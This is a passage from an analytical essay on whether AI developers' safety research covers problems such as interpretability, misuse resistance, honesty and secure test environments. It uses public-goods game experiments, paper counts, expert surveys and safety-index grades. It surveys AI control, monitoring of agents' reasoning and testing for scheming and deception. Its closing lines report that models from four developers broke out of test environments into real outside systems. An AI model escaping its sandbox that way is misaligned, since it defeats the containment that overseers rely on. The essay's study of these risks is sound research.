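In *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, Spiller and Bolle (2017) compared games that need different numbers of contributors, from one (a volunteer's dilemma) to everyone (a form of assurance game). In each round, four people separately chose whether to contribute, and all four got the benefit if at least *k* of them did. Everyone played eight rounds with each value of *k* from 1 to 4, in a new random group each time.

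In one version, contributing cost each member 40% of what the good was worth to them. In another, the four members' costs were 22.5%, 25%, 27.5% and 30% of that value, and in a third they were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Spiller and Bolle report how often people contributed, and the table below shows how often groups would have succeeded at those rates if their members had chosen independently.

| Contributors needed | All costs 40% | Costs from 22.5% to 30% | Costs from 10% to 40% |
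|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| 2 | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 78% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% | 75% |

(The 44% is the average of separate calculations for the first and second halves of the sessions, because behaviour changed so much between them.)

In all three versions, people contributed more often when the good needed more contributors. With costs of 40%, the contribution rate rose from 36% when one contributor was enough to about 78% when all four were necessary. Groups were still less likely to succeed, because fewer members could stay out without the group failing.

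When one contributor was enough, groups did better than the theory for identical players predicts. The volunteer's dilemma formula predicts that a group of four with costs of 40% will succeed 71% of the time, but the observed rates imply 83%. *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (Bolle, 2017) fitted the same data with a model in which some people always contribute, whatever the game. These people made up between 11% and 23% of participants, depending on the dataset. If the true figure is 15%, a group of four has a 48% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of eight has a 73% chance. This may be why larger groups in experiments don't fail as often as the theory predicts.

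These people play the same role as the devoted actor in Bindewald's theorem, although the experimenters gave them the same payoffs as everyone else. But nothing in the experiment spreads them across different goods. If developers who cared strongly about all four safety problems solved each problem 83% of the time, independently of the others, they would cover all four a little under half the time. They would also waste effort. With costs of 40%, two or more people would have volunteered about 45% of the time, although one was enough.

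The game that needs all four contributors most closely matches moderate concern for all. In the running example, each developer contributes 25 to a problem it values at 50, so its contribution is half the benefit, a slightly worse ratio than the 40% in the experiment. According to risk dominance, one theory of how people choose between equilibria, people make the choice that is safer when they are unsure what the others will do. The theory's prediction that nobody would contribute in this game is clearly wrong.

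People contributed much more in this game after practice. They chose to contribute 63% of the time when the game came in the first half of a session and 93% when it came in the second, which implies success rates of about 16% and 73%. They apparently learned to expect cooperation even though their partners kept changing. Developers may not get as many attempts to learn this.

Lower costs also helped. When contributing cost about a quarter of the benefit, groups did better if they needed all four members (83%) than if they needed only three (66%). If a group needs only three, a member can hope to stay out and still benefit, but if it needs all four, anyone who stays out loses the benefit too. So moderate shared concern may work fairly well if each developer's part costs little and everyone knows that the project would fail if any developer stayed out.

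### Whether the best-placed volunteer acts

In theory, the best-placed volunteer may be either the least likely to act, as in the mixed equilibrium, or the one everyone expects to act, as Schelling suggested. Spiller and Bolle's games with unequal costs can help to settle this. These are the contribution rates when one volunteer was enough:

| | Lowest cost | Second lowest | Second highest | Highest cost |
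|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% | 67.6% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 27.7% |
| Costs of 22.5%, 25%, 27.5% and 30% | 38.9% | 49.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Mixed equilibrium for the second set of costs | 26% | 33% | 39% | 44% |

When costs differed a lot, the person with the lowest cost was about twice as likely to volunteer as anyone else. When they differed only slightly, the person with the second-lowest cost volunteered most often. In both versions, the person with the lowest cost was more likely to volunteer than the person with the highest, which is the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts.

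But people didn't always leave the job to the person with the lowest cost, as they would if Schelling's idea worked perfectly. Even when that cost was only 10%, the person stayed out about a third of the time, and some of the others often volunteered as well. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in which punishing a wrongdoer was a volunteer's dilemma, and according to Bolle, people in them also coordinated only partly on the person with the lowest cost.

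The experiment weakens the hope that small differences in developers' priorities would be enough to get safety problems covered. The average cost of volunteering was almost the same in both versions, and the wider spread of costs raised the estimated success rate only from 85% to 88%. Both rates fall well short of the certainty that the theorem predicts. Even the person with the highest cost would have gained by volunteering if nobody else did, so the person with the lowest cost always had a reason to wait.

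### Naming who has to contribute

Groups can also settle who should act by talking about it. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports experiments in which each member of a small group could give a fixed amount of money, and the group got a public good if enough members gave. Some groups could talk first, and they worked out exactly how many contributors they needed and chose who would give. These groups always got the good, with almost no wasted contributions.

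Other groups faced the same problem but couldn't talk. They got too few contributions 35% of the time. When they succeeded, slightly more than half had more contributors than they needed, so fewer than a third of these groups had exactly the number they needed.

van de Kragt and colleagues think that naming people works because each of them knows that the good depends on their contribution, and that the other named people are in the same position. Spiller and Bolle found a weaker version of this effect without any talking. If a person's choice had been decisive in one round, that person was more likely to contribute in the next, even though the group had changed.

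Talking may also have helped in other ways, such as by making people trust each other more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming contributors. But it suggests that a group can divide up the work without having different preferences. Developers who all cared strongly about every safety problem might get most of the benefit of distinct specialities by agreeing on who would solve which, provided each was willing to do the work it was assigned.

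### What students can show about companies

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums. Average earnings were 11.42 euros in Corazzini and colleagues' experiment and about 16 dollars in Takeuchi and Seki's. Spiller and Bolle's experiment provides a little evidence on whether the size of the stakes matters. In the version where contributing cost 40% of the benefit, half the members had twice as much at stake as the others, with a cost of 32 cents instead of 16. Both halves contributed at nearly the same rate, except when all four members had to contribute, when the rates were 81% and 74%. This is some evidence that the ratio of cost to benefit matters more than the amounts, but it is very weak evidence about decisions involving millions of dollars.

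People's generosity is also a poor guide to what companies will do. In Takeuchi and Seki's experiment, people gave away 500 points for a personal return of at most 250 in more than a third of their choices. A student can do this out of kindness, but a company's managers may have to justify a similar loss to investors. On the other hand, most of these experiments prevented people from talking, while companies can talk, publish their plans and sign contracts. Those experiments may therefore underestimate how well companies can divide up work.

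Participants also knew exactly what success was worth to them, and usually how much effort it needed, while developers often know neither. No participant fell behind a competitor by contributing, but a developer might.

Experiments are better at testing claims about how people reason in a given game. Many people contribute even when one theory predicts that nobody will. This finding is useful because the people who make company decisions also have to guess what others will do. But the experimenter decides how much each participant values each good, so no experiment of this kind can show whether any real developer cares enough about a safety problem to solve it alone.

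## What developers publish and what experts call neglected

Outsiders can't see how much a developer would pay to solve a given safety problem, but its publications show what some of its researchers spend their time on. Counts of these publications suggest that the leading developers emphasise different problems but overlap a great deal, and that some problems get little attention from any of them.

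### Eighty papers from three developers

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included only work relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents, and put each of the 80 papers in the category that fitted it best. They also considered how each kind of research might benefit a company by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation or making its product more useful.

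| Area | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their outputs | 31 | More helpful models and fewer offensive answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model reaches its outputs | 19 | Appeal to technical recruits, and a head start if rules require explainable decisions |
| Robustness: making models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, and customers with higher-stakes uses |
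| Safety evaluations: testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking: finding and reducing any tendency to acquire power | 3 | Little for now, and it may make models less useful |
| Honest AI: getting models to report what they know accurately | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design: replacing today's training methods with ones that are easier to prove safe | 2 | Little, because any benefit is distant |
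| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Fewer privacy leaks and easier compliance with privacy law |
| Model organisms: building models that misbehave in order to study them | 1 | Little, and it may bring alarm, regulation or legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Systems that cooperate better, but little blame to avoid |
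| Control: limiting the harm a model can do even if it is inclined to cause some | 0 | The ability to use models it can't fully trust |

The top two areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Of the four problems in the running example, understanding a model's internals is well covered, with 19 papers. Resistance to misuse falls mostly under robustness, which has 10. Honesty has 3, and secure test environments have no category.

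The most popular area is also the most commercially useful. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. Developers have reason to do this work whatever their rivals do, so the area hardly needs a specialist.

Interpretability is the clearest example of a speciality. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, roughly two thirds of the total. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's own values and history more than incentives that all companies share. Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and interactions between AI systems, but the search missed its relevant papers, for example because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

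Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis of incentives, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow. If that happens, any specialities that depend on those values may weaken.

### Three areas expected to stay neglected

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, because the incentives to work on them seemed unlikely to improve much.

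Model organisms have done better than that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, lists them among the topics of Anthropic's fellowship programme and of a mentoring scheme with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety also describes a burst of related work on why training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave generally. Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues said the company might continue with them against its apparent incentives. That it has continued is modest evidence for the idea behind Bindewald's theorem, that one sufficiently motivated actor can keep a problem from being ignored.

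*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that only 19 of 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 were mainly about multi-agent safety. When several companies' systems cause harm together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so no company has a strong reason to prevent such harm.

One developer may also be unable to solve this problem alone. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies might have to cooperate to test how their systems interact, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets. The theorem requires an actor that can achieve the goal by itself, so it wouldn't apply if developers had to cooperate, however much one of them cared.

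Safety by design gets much of its support from outside the developers. ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into one version. Google DeepMind runs a fund for outside researchers that includes "robust safety guarantees" among its priorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long promoted a more theoretical version, has moved away from that work because it doubts that significant results will come in time.

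Control had no papers in 2024 either, but Delaney and colleagues thought companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. This seems to have happened. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the nonprofit Redwood Research developed the approach with money from philanthropists, and that Google DeepMind later endorsed it. OpenAI now has one of its most capable models monitor its internal coding agents, reading their reasoning as well as their actions. A problem that no developer would take on at first can still get covered if someone else pays for the early, uncertain stage.

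### What the rest of the field works on

Universities and other researchers might fill the gaps that developers leave, but they seem to have crowded into a few subjects too. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. These are the largest topics and some of the smallest over the whole period:

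| Main topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goals and choices) | 37 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Model organisms | 3 |
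| Control | 2 |

The top three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 papers. Silva and Oduro used 19 topics, so an even spread would have put about 115 papers in each. Some problems are harder or more important than others, so the spread doesn't need to be exactly even. But several topics still had only a handful of papers after the field grew nearly fortyfold, so growth alone doesn't seem to guarantee coverage.

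These papers come from the whole field, so they can't show what any particular developer is doing, but they show that outsiders favour some of the same subjects as developers. Interpretability and training on human feedback were the most common subjects in the 2024 count of company papers, and interpretability and alignment training make up 53% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's set.

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned about what the usual definition of AI safety leaves out. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. Researchers who study racial harm mostly publish it as AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 safety and ethics papers and found that about 95% didn't engage with the other field.

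Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that if two groups divide the work neatly between them, problems where their subjects meet can be missed. Bindewald's theorem can't account for this possible drawback of distinct specialities because it starts from a fixed list of goals. If the list has four problems and four developers each solve a different one, coverage is full by definition, even if the list omits a fifth problem.

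### Harm from models in everyday use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for research on what happens after companies release their models. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

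Only 4% of the companies' papers covered any of these subjects. The universities did little better, at 6%. (These figures give each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.)

The universities published 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but the ratio varied a lot by subject. They published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medical uses to the companies' 9. The counts were much closer on accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, at 28 to 24. This fits the expectation that companies work hardest on failures that hurt their customers, since misinformation mostly harms other people, while inaccurate answers annoy paying customers.

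Strauss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. Research on a product's harms can put off customers, invite regulation or provide evidence for a lawsuit, and developers already faced nearly 30 lawsuits alleging copyright infringement. They also think concern about human extinction draws attention to the model itself and away from how people use it.

Outsiders can't easily study these harms in the companies' place, because only the companies have detailed records of how people use their models. University researchers may be willing to do the work, but the companies have reasons not to. The theorem requires the same actor to be both able and willing. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access to the records, along with legal protection for companies that share them.

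A keyword search will miss some relevant work. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on how criminals and others have misused their models, and these may not look like research papers. But reports on misuse that a company has caught contain little information about harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which none of the company papers covered.

### What developers say they prioritise

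The Future of Life Institute compared the safety plans of nine developers and counted the papers on extreme risks that they published from January 2023 to May 2026. The table shows six of these developers.

| Developer | Stated priorities or published plans | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability tools that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027; overlapping safety tests | 46 |
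| Google DeepMind | Preventing misuse and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend); practical uses of interpretability | 40 |
| OpenAI | Keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring; several layers of defence | 28 |
| Meta | A framework for catastrophic risks, which now includes loss of control over AI | 9 |
| Alibaba | No public strategy for extreme risks | 4 |
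| xAI | A framework for managing risks, but no evidence of a meaningful safety team | 0 |

The other three (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) had no qualifying papers. Z.ai said it had an internal strategy for extreme risks, and supported keeping models' reasoning understandable to people. The Institute didn't assess Microsoft, which has published research on red-teaming.

Anthropic's emphasis on interpretability and OpenAI's on monitoring written reasoning look like real leanings, but they are far from distinct specialities. According to the Institute, researchers at all three leading developers offer mentoring on the same topics, including control, model organisms and model internals. Cornes and Itaya's model, which assumes that contributions simply add up, would predict much less overlap.

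The developers differ much more in how much they publish. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%, so the other six developers add little to coverage by this measure. However, several of the six release their models for anyone to download, which lets outside researchers study them in ways that most closed models don't allow.

Developers' published policies for handling severe risks are even more alike. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes the same basic approach at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI: test models for dangerous capabilities during development, and add safeguards if any turn up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI. According to Silva and Oduro, the policies converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking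 and loss of control. Two exceptions are NVIDIA's policy, which also covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

This shared focus isn't necessarily wasteful. If Anthropic tests whether its model helps with biological weapons, the results don't show whether Google's model does, so both companies have to run tests. It makes more sense for developers to specialise in inventing tests than in running them.

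The developers' different specialities may share a weakness. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Institute questioned both interpretability and the monitoring of written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". If they are right, Anthropic and OpenAI have specialised in different ways of detecting a dangerous model, and neither would make the model safe.

Treating a company as a single actor with its own priorities may also be misleading. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is broadly true, a developer's speciality depends largely on which researchers it hires, and the company can lose that speciality when they leave.

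### When a developer drops a line of work

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. The team had studied how to keep control of AI systems more capable than people, partly by using AI to help with the research. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said he would continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI, although the company had several other safety teams and was planning one on misalignment.

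So at least some of the work continued, because a rival valued it too. That couldn't happen in Bindewald's theorem, where nobody else cares enough about a lost specialist's goal to take over. The overlap that makes developers' specialities less distinct also allowed this work to continue at another developer. From 2024 to 2025, the Future of Life Institute's count of papers rose from 11 to 20 for Anthropic and fell from 12 to 9 for OpenAI, though one researcher's move can't explain much of that.

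In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards more practical methods. They would judge these methods partly by how well they performed on specific tasks. Arb Research's list of people working on reverse engineering includes researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they were already listed before this change. Unless one of those companies added staff, the total effort on reverse engineering fell.

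Research on bias is different because companies in general have lost interest in it. Strauss and colleagues report that only university researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias in generative AI. These researchers have in a sense taken over the work, but they can't see most of the evidence.

xAI seems to have stopped its early work on a strategy for extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute found a risk framework from August 2025 but no evidence of progress since. Other developers study the same risks and may produce methods that xAI could use, but only xAI can build those methods into its models before release.

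### What experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers which technical problems most deserved funding. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded, about half of them from universities. The survey divided the field into 105 areas and encouraged respondents to rate only the areas they knew.

Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 in two ways. Importance meant how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get an overall score. These were the top eight areas, with the number of raters in brackets:

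| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
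| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring and testing multi-agent systems | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

The exact order means very little with so few raters. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third place, and a 3 would have put it sixth. Different people also rated different areas, usually ones close to their own work, so a high score for an area may partly reflect the enthusiasm of its own researchers. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable than those ranked above it because 16 people rated it.

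The survey covered importance and tractability, but not how much work was already being done, so an area can score highly and still have plenty of people working on it. To find neglected problems, we have to compare the ratings with the paper counts.

All the areas in the multi-agent safety category ranked in the top 30 of the 105, but multi-agent safety accounts for less than 1% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Testing for dangerous capabilities was also rated highly and has very few conference papers, but companies and government institutes already do a good deal of it and often publish the results elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues still think it needs more money.

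Respondents considered some security problems very important but too big to address with $10 million. Isolating the computing environments where models run, a problem close to the secure test environments in the running example, scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 and 2.75. A small developer could care more than anyone about such a problem and still be unable to reach the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for these areas.

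The survey's ranking leaves out 29 areas because too few people rated them. Some may be unimportant, but others may have few raters because hardly anyone works on them. A survey in which people rate their own subjects can easily miss the most neglected problems.

### What publication counts miss

Developers keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues expect this especially for robustness, because a published defence can help attackers, and for honesty, because the methods may also improve a company's products. A shortage of honesty papers could therefore mean that companies are neglecting the topic or that they find the research too valuable to share. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that AI researchers in general published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. A drop in the number of papers may therefore reflect secrecy as much as a loss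 of interest.

The result also depends on which publications are counted. In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify publications by title and found that safety made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's posts. A reader replied that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke hadn't included. Another pointed out that companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable, so outsiders can't work out what share of the companies' total research goes to safety.

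In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from before November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a subject that hardly features in developers' plans. The review left out most of the preprints and online posts where developers often publish first.

Counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. Strauss and colleagues counted more citations for OpenAI's 64 papers on generative AI than for Carnegie Mellon University's 878. Citations don't measure quality either, since a famous company gets more readers, but the difference shows that the number of papers is a poor measure of influence.

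What developers publish is also a poor guide to what they spend. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training, and most of that work goes into products. Developers also fund research that others publish. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute set up to fund independent research. Government institutes like this one also do their own research, particularly on testing models, so a developer may publish little on a problem because a government is already working on it.

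Most importantly, the number of papers on a problem doesn't measure how close it is to being solved. Three papers might be enough to solve one problem, while 761 might leave another far from solved. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded each developer on how well it was preparing for extreme risks from future AI, taking its published research into account, and gave Anthropic, which had the most papers, a D+.

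## Whether one developer's solution reaches the others' models

In Bindewald's theorem, one actor's success counts for everybody. That makes sense for a radio station, which anyone can tune in to once it exists, but a safety property has to hold in each developer's own models. If Developer 3 discovers how to make models honest, Developer 1's models stay the same until Developer 1 uses the discovery too. Coverage therefore also depends on transfer, in which one developer adopts a solution that another found.

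The four developers and four problems form a grid of 16 cells. If each specialist solves its own problem, they fill only the diagonal:

| | Internals | Misuse | Honesty | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | Solved | | | |
| Developer 2 | | Solved | | |
| Developer 3 | | | Solved | |
| Developer 4 | | | | Solved |

Somebody has solved every problem, so coverage is full by the theorem's standard, but 12 of the 16 cells are empty.

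Suppose each developer adopts each of the other three solutions with probability 0.5, independently. On average, these adoptions fill six more cells, bringing the total to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. But a given developer has only a 12.5% chance of adopting all three solutions and so having all four properties. To have an even chance of all four, it would need to adopt each solution with a probability of about 79%. For an even chance that all four developers have all four properties, that probability would need to be about 94%.

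Adoptions may also succeed or fail together. If each developer adopts either everything or nothing, with equal probability, average coverage is still 62.5%, but a given developer now has a 50% chance of having all four properties. The empty cells are all in the rows of developers that adopted nothing, so the remedy is to persuade those companies. If instead each method is equally likely to work for everyone or only for its inventor, a given developer's chance of having all four properties is again 12.5%. The empty cells are then all in the columns of methods that work only for their inventors, so someone has to find better methods, and persuasion won't help.

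If all four developers work only on misuse, each in its own models, they also fill four cells of the grid, the misuse column. So if solutions don't transfer between developers, distinct specialities fill no more of the grid than the weakest kind of shared focus.

Specialists may even protect the public less than developers who share a focus. A criminal can go to whichever developer has the weakest defences, so resistance to misuse is fully effective only if every developer's model has it. A shared focus guarantees that one problem is solved in every model. If four specialists adopt each other's solutions with probability *p*, they solve 4*p*³ problems in every model on average, which is more than one only if *p* is above 0.63. An honest model, by contrast, is useful to its own users whatever the other models are like, so for problems like honesty, any transfer of solutions puts the specialists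 ahead.

### Methods that spread, and a promise that some companies didn't keep

Sparse autoencoders are a technical method that spread from one developer to others. They are small networks that break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Anthropic researchers published work applying them to a very small model in 2023. By summer 2024, OpenAI had trained one on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released a large set for its open Gemma 2 models. In March 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The method had reached all three developers but hadn't solved the problem at any of them, so its spread didn't lead to more safety problems being covered.

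Safety frameworks, the developers' published policies for handling severe risks, spread more widely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. Companies began voluntarily publishing such policies that month, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve companies have published frameworks, and all of them are among these twenty.

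The other eight companies are the clearest example of developers not adopting a method. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that made the promise but hadn't published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework.

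Motivation seems to explain this better than secrecy or cost. Twelve examples are public, and METR's *Published company policies* points to drafts that METR wrote as illustrations. According to the Institute's reviewers, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI, and Z.ai leaves the matter to government guidance.

A framework may also have little effect on the models. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions.

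Developers can also drop safeguards they have adopted. METR's archive holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Version 3.0, the first of those five, weakened a commitment to pause development unilaterally. Under it, Anthropic would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has started to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. If each developer keeps its safeguards only while its rivals keep theirs, the developers are again in an assurance game.

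Outside evaluators are another route by which one developer's solution could reach the others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One team could examine all four companies, which might never have opened their internal systems to each other. But an evaluator can only identify safety problems that a developer hasn't covered, and the developer still has to address them.

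### What helps and hinders adoption

A developer has to publish a safety method before others can use it, and releasing the code makes it easier to try. The leading developers all build large language models on much the same architecture and train them on much the same kinds of text, so a technique that works on one company's model has a fair chance of working on another's. But this similarity also means the models are likely to share weaknesses.

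Some solutions are harder to transfer between developers. A developer can read about a rival's misuse filter in an afternoon, but it still has to train a filter on its own rules and users' requests, and pay to run it on every conversation. Secure test environments depend on how a company has set up its computers. A method for monitoring a model's written reasoning is of little use to a developer whose models' reasoning isn't readable.

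The theorem's conditions can also discourage developers from adopting each other's solutions. In the earlier example, each developer valued the other three problems at only 10, so it didn't duplicate the specialists' work. But if retraining and testing cost 20, a developer that values the result at 10 won't adopt a rival's finished solution either, even if the solution itself is free.

A milder speciality works better here. Suppose each developer has a motivation of 110 towards its own problem and 30 towards each of the others, for the same total of 200 as the original specialists. If solving a problem takes a one-off effort of 100, each developer still solves only its own problem, as in the theorem. But it now also adopts any solution that takes an effort of less than 30 to adopt, so if adoption takes an effort of 20, every developer ends up with solutions to all the problems.

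Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, Anthropic gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's and lets METR publish its conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this arrangement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That evidence concerned how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, rather than a safety method. But a developer with the same motive could withhold safety methods that also improve its products, which are the ones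 rivals would most want to adopt.

### How reviewers grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a filled-in version of the grid, although its columns are areas of company practice and not safety problems. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws.
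- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers how well a company's policy identifies, measures and treats risks, and who is responsible for them.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping much more capable AI under control.
- Governance covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

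The overall score is out of 4.3.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
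| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F (0.33) |

Anthropic has the highest or joint highest grade in all six areas, and the same three companies lead in almost all of them. If the developers had distinct specialities, each would have its best grades in a different area. Most of the gaps are instead concentrated in particular companies, as they would be if some companies adopted good practices in general and others didn't.

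The best grade for existential safety is a D+. In the previous edition, every company got a D or an F, according to Fortune (2025). Companies with low grades can't catch up by copying a leader, because no leader has a good solution.

All or nearly all the developers also share some narrower weaknesses. For the flagship models the index examined, no developer had run trials with people to measure how much the model increased a person's ability to cause harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Frameworks rarely state their danger thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell what would trigger stronger safeguards.

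Other weaknesses vary between companies. Five of the nine have published a safety framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind earned praise for its watermarks, Meta for offering rewards to people who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe, and OpenAI for its reports on malicious uses of its models. These seem like practices other companies could adopt without first solving a research problem.

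The grades partly measure openness, because the Institute relied mainly on public information that it couldn't verify, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. A company could get an F for doing nothing or for disclosing nothing. The panel also used no fixed weights, so reviewers could give the same grade for different reasons. METR's comparison of safety frameworks avoids some of these problems by describing what the documents have in common without scoring them, but it covers only what companies promise.

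### Similar failures at four developers

Secure test environments are one of the four problems in the running example. In 2026 several of these environments failed, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems during tests.

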